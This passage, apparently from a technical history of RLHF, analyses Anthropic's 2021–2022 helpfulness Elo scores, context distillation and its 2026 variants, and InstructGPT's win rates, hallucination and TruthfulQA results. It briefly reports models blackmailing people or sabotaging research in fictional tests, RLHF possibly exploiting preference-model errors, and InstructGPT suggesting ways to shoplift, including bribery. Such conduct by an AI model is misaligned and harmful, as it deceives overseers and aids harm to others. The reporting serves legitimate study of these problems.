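| 200M to 800M | 66% | 115 | 108 |
| 800M to 3B | 60% | 70 | 64 |
| 3B to 13B | 66% | 115 | 116 |
| 13B to 52B | 55% | 35 | 13 |

These scores reproduce all ten win rates to within about 3 percentage points, so a single scale works well here. The only gap that changes much in relative terms is the one between the 13B and 52B models. Labelers preferred the 52B model in 55% of direct comparisons between the two. But it did no better than the 13B model against the three smaller models, winning 84%, 75% and 66% of comparisons, compared with 87%, 74% and 66% for the 13B model. These indirect results suggest that the two models were level, and the fitted gap is 13 points.

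Askell and colleagues thought the most striking result was that the scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size up to 13B, and then hardly rise at all. The exact sizes of the smallest and the 13B model differ by a factor of 66, or about six doublings, so each doubling was worth about 48 Elo points. In other words, labelers would prefer a model to one half its size about 57% of the time. A straight line between those two models would put the 800M model at 97 points and the 3B model at 180, quite close to the fitted 108 and 172. (The step to 3B looks small partly because it is small. The exact sizes are 810M and 2.7B, a factor of 3.3, while the next step is a factor of 4.8.)

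### Why the scores level off after 13B

If the line had continued, the 52B model would have scored about 95 Elo points more than the 13B model. Its win rates against the four smaller models, from largest to smallest, would have been about 63%, 77%, 83% and 90%. The actual win rates were 55%, 66%, 75% and 84%, which are 6 to 11 percentage points lower. Choices from the same conversation are not independent, so the true margins of error may be up to twice as large as the simple formula gives. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain four shortfalls of this size.

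Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the flattening of the Elo scores to the labelers, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. They suggested that labelers may need detailed instructions to tell apart models much larger than 10B, and noted that OpenAI had seen something similar when people judged news articles written by GPT-3. The contrast with the trained, hourly-paid labelers in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work makes this explanation believable.

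Simple carelessness would not produce this pattern, though. If labelers had picked at random in 20% of comparisons, their careful choices would have favoured the 13B model over the 3B model 70% of the time, a gap of 147 points, and the 52B model over the 13B model 56% of the time, a gap of 44. The last gap would still be much smaller than the one before. The labelers could be the cause only if they were worse at judging strong models in particular. They might, for example, have noticed confused or off-topic answers but not checked whether fluent ones were right.

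That would also explain why the 52B model did no better than the 13B model against smaller models such as the 3B. Apparently its extra ability didn't reduce the failures that these labelers noticed.

The requests may have been too easy, which would have much the same effect. Labelers made up their own, but Anthropic's suggestions included a cherry tart recipe, songs similar to one's favourite music, and fractions for a third-grader. A 13B model might handle many of these so well that a better model could improve little on its answers. Other suggestions were harder, such as explaining a convoluted legal contract or fixing a bug in JavaScript code, but a labeler would need some expertise to judge the answers. It is therefore difficult to separate the effect of easy requests from that of inexpert labelers. Giving the same labelers harder requests whose answers they could check, or giving the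 same requests to experts, would have helped to do so, but the 2021 paper reports neither experiment.

The smaller buttons could have made the last gap look narrower too. If labelers had no real preference in half of the comparisons between the 13B and 52B models, and clicked a small button roughly at random, an overall win rate of 55% would mean that the 52B model won 60% of the rest, a lead of 70 Elo points. But having no preference half of the time would also be a sign that the models' answers were often about equally good for the purpose.

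Some of the flattening may also have been real. Every model trained on the same 400 billion tokens, which is about 31 tokens per parameter for the 13B model but only 8 for the 52B model. Another experiment in the paper gives some reason to think the 52B model itself was partly responsible. The researchers trained preference models of each size on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with no labelers involved, and the 52B model again departed from the trend. They didn't know why, but listed too little data and poorly chosen training settings among the possible causes.

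But the same 52B preference model was significantly better than the smaller ones at learning new tasks afterwards. The most likely explanation is that the extra parameters did make it more capable, perhaps by less than the trend predicted, and that this test was poor at detecting the difference. The labelers may well be part of the reason, as Askell and colleagues thought, but the paper's data can't show how much was due to the labelers and how much to the requests.

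### How context distillation works

The HHH prompt took up roughly 6,700 of the 8,192 tokens that Anthropic's models could process at once, leaving about 1,500 for the conversation. It also used memory and computation whenever someone started a chat.

Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations, so that they can be left out of the prompt, has two problems. The more basic one is that fine-tuning raises the probability of the conversations themselves, while a prompt changes the probability of the text that follows them. The conversations are also a tiny amount of text, and a model trained on them repeatedly may lose other abilities.

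Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with counting. A model that has the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the same list learns to continue a sequence with great confidence, but no amount of fine-tuning makes it give a high probability to 64 when it starts with a blank page, because 64 never appears in the list. In the same way, fine-tuning on the HHH prompt makes a model give a high probability to the conversations already in the prompt, such as those about spaghetti and Thomas Jefferson. Anthropic wanted a model that gave a high probability to the fifteenth conversation, the one that would follow those in the prompt.

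Context distillation trains for this directly. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is some other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training, the quantity to minimize is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

This is the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities with the prompt and the new model's probabilities without it. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

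The researchers worked in two stages. First they assembled a large set of texts, half ordinary pretraining data and half questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. They labelled the Stack Exchange answers as the assistant's so that the material would resemble the conversations they wanted. They placed the HHH prompt before each text, followed by a marker that opens the user's turn. They then ran the 52B model over the result to compute probabilities for the next token at each position in the text, without generating any new text, and stored the 50 highest probabilities at each position.

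They then removed the prompt and trained models of every size to match the stored probabilities. The vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, so the researchers combined all those outside the top 50 into a 51st category. If $q_i$ is the prompted model's probability for category $i$ and $p_i$ is that of the model in training, the loss at each position is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{51} q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

In a simplified case with three categories, the prompted model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model in training gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. The loss is $0.6\ln 6 + 0.3\ln 1 + 0.1\ln\frac{1}{6}$, or about 0.90. Training lowers it by shifting probability from the third category to the first, and leaves the second unchanged because both models already give it 30%.

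The equation describes a model learning from a prompted copy of itself, but the stored probabilities all came from the 52B model. The distilled 13B model therefore learned to imitate a prompted model four times its size. Its score is harder to interpret because it reflects both the larger teacher and the removal of the prompt.

### How close the distilled models came

Labelers preferred the distilled models to the prompted ones 46% of the time at both sizes, a deficit of about 28 Elo points. (The main text gives the prompted version's win rate as about 53%, but the table implies 54%.) The larger teacher evidently did not give the distilled 13B model an advantage over the prompted one.

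A win rate of 46%, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, is about 1.7 standard errors below an even split. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. When the two sizes are pooled, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors if every comparison is independent, or about 1.2 if all the choices within each conversation went the same way. The true figure is probably in between. The distilled models also had only one opponent each, so their scores can't be checked against other results. Askell and colleagues call these results weak evidence that distillation made the models slightly worse, which seems right.

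Any Elo loss from context distillation was small compared with the 115-point gap between the 3B and 13B models, and distillation left the whole context window free for the conversation. Anthropic made the distilled 52B model its baseline in 2022.

It is less clear that distillation was much better than fine-tuning on the prompt. Distillation did better on the researchers' own set of about 200 test questions, but most of that advantage disappeared when they also gave the models a short prompt of two conversations. They did not have labelers evaluate a model fine-tuned on the HHH prompt.

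### Context distillation in 2026

Researchers still cite the 2021 paper as the origin of context distillation, but they have mostly changed which text the model learns from. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) sets out the two main versions, which share the same loss. For a request $x$, a context $c$ and an answer $y$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<i})\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)\right],$$

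where the teacher is the model that has the context, the student is the one in training, and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to token $i$. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes the answer. In on-policy distillation the student writes it, and the teacher's probabilities show at each token what the teacher would have preferred. The 2021 method also counts as off-policy, although there the text came from existing documents and neither model wrote it.

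Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, argue that off-policy training has two faults. The student only practises continuing text that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. The direction of the KL divergence also punishes the student for missing anything the teacher might write, so a small student spreads its probability too thinly. They reversed the direction, which instead punishes the student for writing things that the teacher considers unlikely. They tested both versions using prompts that another method had optimised for answering medical questions and for spotting harmful content. These are the percentages of correct answers:

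| Model and task | No prompt | Prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful content | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful content | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmful content | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

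In all six cases both kinds of distilled model beat the prompted one, whereas in 2021 labelers slightly preferred the prompted models. The two results don't really conflict, because the models were distilled for different uses. Ye and colleagues distilled on questions from the same collections as their test, so the student models were trained on a narrow task with right answers. Anthropic distilled on general text and then let people ask for anything. The 2026 results show that distillation doesn't have to lose part of the prompt's effect, though the 2021 scores might suggest that it does.

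On-policy training also has a weakness, which Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated on mathematics problems in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*. On-policy distillation worked better than off-policy when the student could already solve a problem more than 60% of the time. When the student had failed all 128 attempts, off-policy distillation helped a lot but on-policy distillation barely helped, because a student can't learn from corrections to the second half of a solution if it never writes the first half. They also taught models invented facts, such as the name of someone's coach. On-policy students took longer to learn longer answers, while off-policy students learned answers of all lengths quickly. To address these problems, the researchers let the teacher rewrite only the part of an answer that went wrong.

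A pretrained language model can already be polite and admit uncertainty, so the HHH prompt would probably suit either version. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar idea for refusing harmful requests. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student with safety instructions added, and the two differ mostly in the first ten or so tokens, where an answer turns into either compliance or refusal. On-policy training concentrates on those tokens, and the models lost less reasoning ability than they did with ordinary fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues also chose their instructions more systematically than Anthropic did in 2021. They generated 30 candidates and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer from the untrained model into a safe one. Across three instructions with rates from 9% to 78%, a higher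 rate always led to a less harmful model after training.

A model trained to behave as if it had a prompt can perform worse when it is given that prompt again. In *When Context Returns* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained students on-policy and then restored the distilled prompt. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 set-ups, and the prompt often turned correct answers into wrong ones. Training had adjusted only how the student behaves without the prompt, so nothing kept its behaviour with the prompt steady. Adding a penalty for giving different answers with and without the prompt reduced the damage in 12 of the 14 set-ups. The 2021 loss also does nothing to keep the student's behaviour with the prompt steady.

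Context distillation, which leaves the prompt out of the model's input, can also reduce performance. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason at length before answering. They distilled from copies that had privileged information, such as the solution to a problem, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% in relative terms.

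Researchers now use context distillation for much more than improving a model's behavior. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) treats it as a way to put a document's contents into a model's parameters. The usual objection is that it is slow. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that every new context needs its own training run, which takes too long when a user is waiting for an answer. Both papers therefore try to train a system once so that it can then absorb new contexts quickly.

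Askell and colleagues suggested in 2021 that repeated distillation might act as a kind of long-term memory. Ye and colleagues tried something similar, using lessons a model had written down from earlier problems as the context. In Frozen Lake, a text game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, a 1.7B model succeeded 6% of the time on its own, 31% with the best set of lessons in its prompt, and 38% after on-policy distillation. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same method to learn from experience. It also uses a version of Anthropic's storage shortcut, limiting the calculation to 256 tokens per position, compared with Anthropic's 50.

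Commercial developers use it too. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, as its example of a model that acts as its own teacher. A coding task can take hundreds of steps, and a single score at the end does not show which step went wrong. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) explains this problem at more length. Cursor inserts a short hint where the model could have done better, such as before a faulty command, then trains the model to match, without the hint, the probabilities it produces with the hint. Cursor uses this method alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the final score.

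Anthropic has since used a looser form of context distillation on Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in fictional tests. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on well-behaved answers to similar scenarios only lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated the answers with added instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The best set of instructions lowered the rate to about 3%. They attribute the improvement to the answers, which more often explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. This method is closer to supervised fine-tuning than the 2021 one, because Claude learned from the text of the answers instead of a full set of stored probabilities.

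## March 2022: InstructGPT's win rates against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tested models that had learned from people's choices, which none of the models in Anthropic's 2021 test had done. They used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a set of models meant to carry out almost any written request, and paid labelers to compare its answers with GPT-3's. According to OpenAI's January announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), customers received versions trained on the same human data by a slightly different method. The win rates therefore apply to models similar, but not identical, to the ones customers used.

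### How OpenAI set up the comparison

Most of the requests came from customers who had used OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models to try an earlier InstructGPT, trained only on example answers. The researchers split the data by customer, so no customer's requests appeared in both the training and test sets. The test set had 3,196 requests, fewer than two per customer on average, so the comparisons were closer to independent than Anthropic's, which came several at a time from the same conversation.

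OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and chose them with a screening test. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, ranked answers by quality, and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. To pass, they needed roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and an average score of 6 out of 7 for their written replies. Candidates whose idea of a good answer differed greatly from OpenAI's were therefore unlikely to get the job.

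The labelers compared four versions of GPT-3, each in three sizes (1.3B, 6B and 175B):

- Plain GPT-3 received only the customer's request.
- Prompted GPT-3 also received a few-shot prompt, meaning one that includes examples. Two of the researchers held a competition to write it. Each spent an hour on it and entered two attempts, and the winner was the one that led to the highest preference-model score.
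- The supervised model had learned to imitate answers written by labelers. It made 16 passes through the examples. By the usual statistical measure it was overfitting after one, but labelers liked its answers better with more.
- InstructGPT had further training with RLHF, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in to limit losses on other tasks.

The 175B supervised model was the common baseline. A single 6B preference model scored answers from InstructGPT models of all sizes during training, because 175B preference models were less stable to train.

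To collect choices for the preference model, the researchers showed a labeler four to nine answers to the same request. The labeler rated each answer from 1 to 7, then ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers, A to D, contains six choices: A over B, C and D; B over C and D; and C over D. The researchers discarded ties.

When a request has nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so treating the pairs as separate examples would train the preference model on each answer eight times. This caused overfitting, so the researchers processed all the pairs from a request together and averaged the usual preference-model loss over them. A request with nine answers therefore had the same weight as a request with four.

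### The win rates

The best-known result is that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues give no head-to-head win rate for these two models. They base the claim on a chart in which the smaller model has a higher win rate than GPT-3 against the supervised baseline.

An example from OpenAI's announcement helps to explain how a model so much smaller could win. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 continued the prompt as if it were the first item in a list, producing similar requests such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back. A small model that attempts the task will usually beat a large one that doesn't. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the small InstructGPT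 also beat the 175B GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given the few-shot prompt.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports win rates for InstructGPT against several 175B baselines. The table's last column converts each win rate, and the ends of its margin of error, to Elo points.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 | 301 (263 to 346) |
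| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 | 230 (191 to 275) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 | 220 (182 to 263) |
| Supervised baseline | 73.4% ± 2 | 176 (159 to 195) |
| GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | 71% ± 4 | 156 (123 to 191) |

Giving GPT-3 a good prompt cuts InstructGPT's win rate from 85% to 71%, which nearly halves its lead, from about 301 Elo points to 156. The 85% is relevant to a customer who simply types a request, and the 71% to one who knows how to prompt GPT-3 well. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the supervised baseline is a better measure of what RLHF added, because that baseline had already learned from labelers' written answers. It still doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, since InstructGPT had also learned from many more requests.

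FLAN and T0 are collections of public datasets, rewritten so that each task begins with an instruction. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each and used the preference model to pick the best saved version of each model. On the 1-to-7 scale, labelers rated these models about as highly as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. Both collections consist mainly of tasks that a computer can grade, and customers seldom asked for such tasks.

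Ouyang and colleagues understate the gap when they describe the FLAN and T0 models as slightly worse than the supervised baseline. FLAN won only 29.8% of comparisons with the baseline and T0 won 26.8%, so the baseline beat T0 by about as much as InstructGPT beat the baseline.

A single Elo scale doesn't fit these results well. InstructGPT was 176 points ahead of the baseline, which was 175 ahead of T0 and 149 ahead of FLAN. Adding the gaps puts InstructGPT 351 points above T0 and 325 above FLAN, which predicts win rates of 88% and 87%. The actual win rates were 79% and 78%, and the margins of error are too small to explain the difference.

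One possible explanation is that many of the comparisons were effectively coin flips, because a labeler was careless or the answers were about equally good. If 30% of them were, removing the coin flips from the results against the baseline, adding the Elo gaps for the remaining comparisons and then putting the coin flips back predicts win rates of 82% against T0 and 81% against FLAN, both within the margins of error. Ties could have had the same effect if each counted as half a win. The researchers encouraged labelers to mark answers of similar quality as tied, but the paper doesn't explain how the win rates count ties. Whatever the cause, win rates from direct comparisons are safer to use here than sums of Elo gaps.

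It is also uncertain whether the supervised baseline was better than prompted GPT-3. The paper's charts show the baseline ahead, but InstructGPT won slightly more often against the baseline than against prompted GPT-3, which suggests the opposite order. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be due to chance.

### Whose requests, and whose idea of a good answer

Customers had written most of the test requests for a model that follows instructions, which was unfair to GPT-3. People who use GPT-3 learn to begin the answer themselves, as in this typical request: "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." The researchers therefore repeated the test with requests that customers had sent to GPT-3. They left out the few-shot prompt because these requests already suited GPT-3. The results barely changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is good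 evidence that the style of the requests didn't cause InstructGPT's lead.

However, both sets of requests came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Over 96% of the requests were in English.

The labelers had not made the requests themselves, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. This matters more for some requests than for others. One of the paper's sample requests asks for ten science fiction books to read next, and only the customer knows which ones they have already read. Labelers also couldn't see how the customer planned to use an answer. They marked the intention as unclear in 7.9% of the test requests. The win rates therefore measure how often labelers preferred a model's answer, which could differ from how often the customers would have preferred it.

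While collecting training data, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they told labelers that truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, because the researchers really cared about those. An answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless could still win if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, the researchers told labelers to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

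This change matters in one of the paper's examples. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested several methods, including bribing an employee. GPT-3 only listed other questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT's answer is clearly better under the training instructions, but a labeler following the evaluation instructions might well choose GPT-3's useless one.

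InstructGPT was judged by a standard it wasn't trained for, which probably lowered its win rates and makes them more impressive. The effect can't have been large, because few requests involved a conflict between the two standards. Labelers marked only 5% to 7% of the requests used for the preference model as sensitive. OpenAI also found that sexual content, violent content and abuse were equally rare in answers from GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The win rates therefore mostly measure how well the models handled ordinary requests rather than dangerous ones.

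### Checks with other labelers

The same 40 labelers supplied the training data and judged the results, so InstructGPT might have learned their particular tastes. To check this, the researchers hired other labelers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group.

Agreement within each group was similar to that in OpenAI's summarisation work. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and the held-out labelers 77.3% (±1.3). Oddly, the held-out labelers agreed more often even though they had not been screened, and the paper does not explain why. Perhaps they received easier comparisons, since two people will agree more often when one answer is obviously bad.

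In another check, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups. They trained preference models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating until each group had been left out. The models predicted 72.4% of new choices by labelers in the groups they were trained on, and 69.6% of choices by labelers in the group left out. Chance is 50%, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for new labelers. Labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so 72.4% is about as high as could be expected.

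Both checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT had learned only the quirks of its labelers, but they don't test whether it had learned the quirks of OpenAI. The held-out labelers came from the same two companies and presumably judged by the same instructions, and all five groups in the other experiment had passed the same screening. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so the data can't show which requests people would have disagreed about.

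### Invented facts

Labelers also checked for invented information in answers that should have used only the text supplied, such as a summary of an article or a reply to a question about a passage. They found it in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Only 11.8% of the test requests, or roughly 380, called for such answers, so the researchers combined the results for all three model sizes.

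A chart in OpenAI's announcement gives hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for InstructGPT and 7.8% for the supervised model. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT, and the reason for the difference is unclear. By the chart's figures, RLHF more than doubled the hallucination rate compared with supervised fine-tuning, while making the answers more popular with labelers. The paper's introduction compares InstructGPT's rate only with GPT-3's, which gives the impression that popularity and accuracy rose together.

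The supervised model may have made things up less often partly because it wrote less. The labelers' example answers to their own requests averaged only 38 tokens, and on a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the supervised model was producing very short or broken answers. Short answers leave less room for invention and also for useful information. But labelers in the final evaluation were told to put truthfulness above helpfulness in most cases, and they still preferred the model that made more things up.

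### Two accounts of the TruthfulQA result

To measure truthfulness about the world in general, the researchers used *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that test for common misconceptions, which OpenAI had also used for WebGPT. In the original tests, the best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the stricter measure counts only answers that are both truthful and informative.

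On that measure, Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT succeeded about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they describe the improvement as small but significant. The two statements are based on different scoring methods. The results section uses human judgments, while "about twice" matches the automatic scores in the appendix, which average about 40% for InstructGPT and 22% for GPT-3 across three model sizes and three kinds of prompt.

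The automatic scorer was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to predict human judgments of truthfulness. It had been about 90% accurate on earlier models, but Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created the test, explained in a 2022 post that it scored InstructGPT too highly because InstructGPT wrote long answers full of caveats. In the scorer's training data, answers with caveats tended to be true, and long answers usually mention something concrete, which the scorer rated as informative. When Evans and colleagues had people judge a random sample of the answers, InstructGPT's results were lower than those OpenAI had published in January.

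Ouyang and colleagues thank Evans and Lin in the March paper for pointing out the problem, so the stronger claim in its introduction looks like a leftover from the January version. They changed it to "more often than GPT-3" in the later conference version. The small improvement is more credible, and it isn't just a result of how the questions were chosen. Some were chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, but on the remaining questions the gain was only a couple of percentage points smaller.

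InstructGPT may have learned to hedge from its labelers, whom the researchers had told to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The researchers suspected that the preference model had come to favour hedging for its own sake. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and noted a lack of hard scientific evidence. The evaluation instructions expressly told labelers that an answer to a question with a false premise, such as this one, should reject the premise and not call the matter unclear.

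Labelers' preferences and truthfulness diverged most clearly in the smallest InstructGPT. Labelers preferred this 1.3B model's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3, but on truthfulness, human judges found it slightly worse than the 1.3B GPT-3. The automatic scorer rated 29% of its answers truthful and informative in the standard question-and-answer format, compared with 19% for the 1.3B GPT-3.

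## April 2022: what RLHF added to Anthropic's helpfulness scores

Anthropic published its RLHF results a month after OpenAI. Bai and colleagues took the context-distilled models of 2021 and trained them directly on labelers' choices, skipping OpenAI's intermediate step of imitating human-written answers. Comparing a distilled model with its RLHF version therefore isolates the effect of RLHF fairly well. Anthropic's preference models had up to 52B parameters, while OpenAI had used a 6B one.

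### The labelers and their choices

Labelers had the same task as in 2021, choosing the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. (In a separate task, labelers tried to provoke harmful replies, and Anthropic scored harmlessness from those conversations.)

Anthropic checked its labelers' choices much less strictly than OpenAI did. It started with US workers on Mechanical Turk, about 20 of whom supplied roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and kept those who wrote well and on varied subjects, guessing that they would also be better judges of the replies. They added people from Upwork, whom they could pay by the hour, but the Mechanical Turk workers were faster and still supplied about 80% of the comparisons. The helpfulness scores mostly reflect the tastes of about 30 regular labelers. The same pool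 supplied the training data and judged the finished models, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had brought in new labelers as a check.

The researchers compared the labelers' choices with their own only afterwards. On about 320 comparisons, the two groups agreed around 63% of the time, well below the 73% to 77% in OpenAI's summarisation work. If both groups were equally reliable and every pair equally hard, 63% agreement would mean that each person picked the better reply about 75% of the time. The sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, since the preference models were also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

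Random disagreement matters less than this suggests, because a preference model trained on tens of thousands of choices averages much of it out. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, although it had learned from the labelers. But averaging can't remove mistakes that most labelers share. Anthropic told the labelers that lying isn't helpful and warned them about invented web addresses, but they often preferred replies containing links that didn't work.

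Agreement would have been a poor way to select labelers. When the researchers had labelers review each other's conversations, reviewers often agreed less with people who raised difficult subjects, because the replies were harder to tell apart.

Once the researchers had discarded the unsure choices, the helpfulness comparisons came in three batches:

| Batch | Source of the replies | Comparisons |
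|---|---|---|
| Base | Distilled 52B model | 44,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Distilled 52B model, usually showing the best of 16 replies | 52,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 |

### Helpfulness by model size

Bai and colleagues measured win rates against the distilled 52B model. They had dropped top-p sampling because their RLHF models, which were trained without it, gave better replies without it. They thought this change was the main reason the distilled models' scores were closer together than the prompted models' scores had been in 2021. Without top-p sampling, any model occasionally picks a very unlikely word, which may spoil a large model's reply as easily as a small one's.

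Labelers who were used to RLHF models may also have found any two distilled models about equally disappointing. Discarding unsure choices is an unlikely cause, because removing near-ties normally pushes win rates away from 50%.

Labelers preferred the RLHF models to the distilled ones, and preferred RLHF models trained on all three batches to those trained on the first two. The helpful-only model also scored higher on helpfulness than the HH model, which was trained to avoid harm as well.

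The scores of the distilled and RLHF models form roughly parallel lines when plotted against the logarithm of model size, so RLHF added about as many points to a small model as to a large one. Even models less than a fiftieth the size of the largest improved. They might not have, because nearly all the comparisons were between replies from 52B models, which a small model's replies don't much resemble.

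Bai and colleagues conclude that RLHF improved helpfulness far more than making the models larger did. That seems right, but any estimate of how much larger a model would have to be to match the gain from RLHF depends heavily on how spread out the distilled models' scores are. Suppose RLHF adds 150 points. In 2021 each doubling of size added about 48 points, so matching that gain would take about three doublings, or a model nine times as large. If each doubling added only 30 points to the compressed scores of 2022, it would take five doublings, or a model 32 times as large.

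### Fresh comparisons every week

A preference model is least reliable on replies better than those it learned from, and RLHF is meant to produce such replies. Anthropic therefore collected new comparisons with its best RLHF model so far, added them to the old ones, trained a new preference model and a new assistant, and repeated the process. It called this "online" training, although it retrained each model from its starting point every time. RLHF also makes a model's replies less varied, so Anthropic used several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

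The final preference model predicted 74% of labelers' choices in the base batch, 70% in the rejection-sampling batch and 67% in the online batch. Labelers' choices became harder to predict as the replies improved.

The models trained with fresh data also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings than the earlier ones, and their preference model could process twice as much text at once. To isolate the effect of the fresh data, Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with two 52B models. They trained one on the 44,000 base comparisons and the other on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three batches, using identical settings and about the same amount of data. Labelers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

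This rules out the amount of data and the settings as explanations, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the weekly updates. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which used a preference model trained only on the base batch. The labelers had also probably improved during the project, which would make later comparisons better whichever model wrote the replies. In the online phase, labelers from Upwork could edit a reply, and the edited version counted as preferred to the original, though this affected less than 10% of the online batch. Training a third model on equal parts of the base and rejection-sampling batches would have helped to show how much the weekly updates contributed.

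### Choosing the best of several replies

Bai and colleagues also had labelers evaluate rejection sampling on its own. They paired the distilled 52B model with a 52B preference model, and the Elo score rose each time they increased the number of replies per request, $k$, from 1 to 4, then to 16, then to 64.

The expected gain in preference-model score is easy to calculate if the scores of a model's replies follow a normal distribution:

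| Replies generated ($k$) | KL divergence from the distilled model | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 |

Each fourfold increase in work buys a smaller improvement. (Bai and colleagues give the KL divergence for 64 replies as about 4.2, which is $\ln 64$ without the correction of $(k-1)/k$.)

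These tests used models from an earlier stage of the project, so the scores can't be compared directly with the others. Very roughly, the researchers thought their final RLHF models did at least as well as the best of 64 replies. If so, picking from replies the distilled model could already write would have achieved much of what RLHF added. RLHF is still far more practical, because rejection sampling has to generate all 64 replies for every message.

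### Why the predicted scores were too high

A preference model's scores convert to Elo points, so Bai and colleagues could predict how much labelers would like a model at each stage of training. Measured Elo scores rose during training, but by significantly less than predicted.

Labeler noise doesn't obviously explain the mismatch, because the preference model had learned from similarly noisy choices. On ordinary test data, preference models trained only on helpfulness predicted the odds very well. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, which should have made the predicted gaps too small, if anything.

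The researchers suspected three other causes. The conversations used for the prediction differed from those in the labelers' tests. Preferences may not add up along a single line, so large differences in score may overstate the odds. And RLHF may have found replies that exploit the preference model's errors. To separate these, they calculated Elo scores in four ways:

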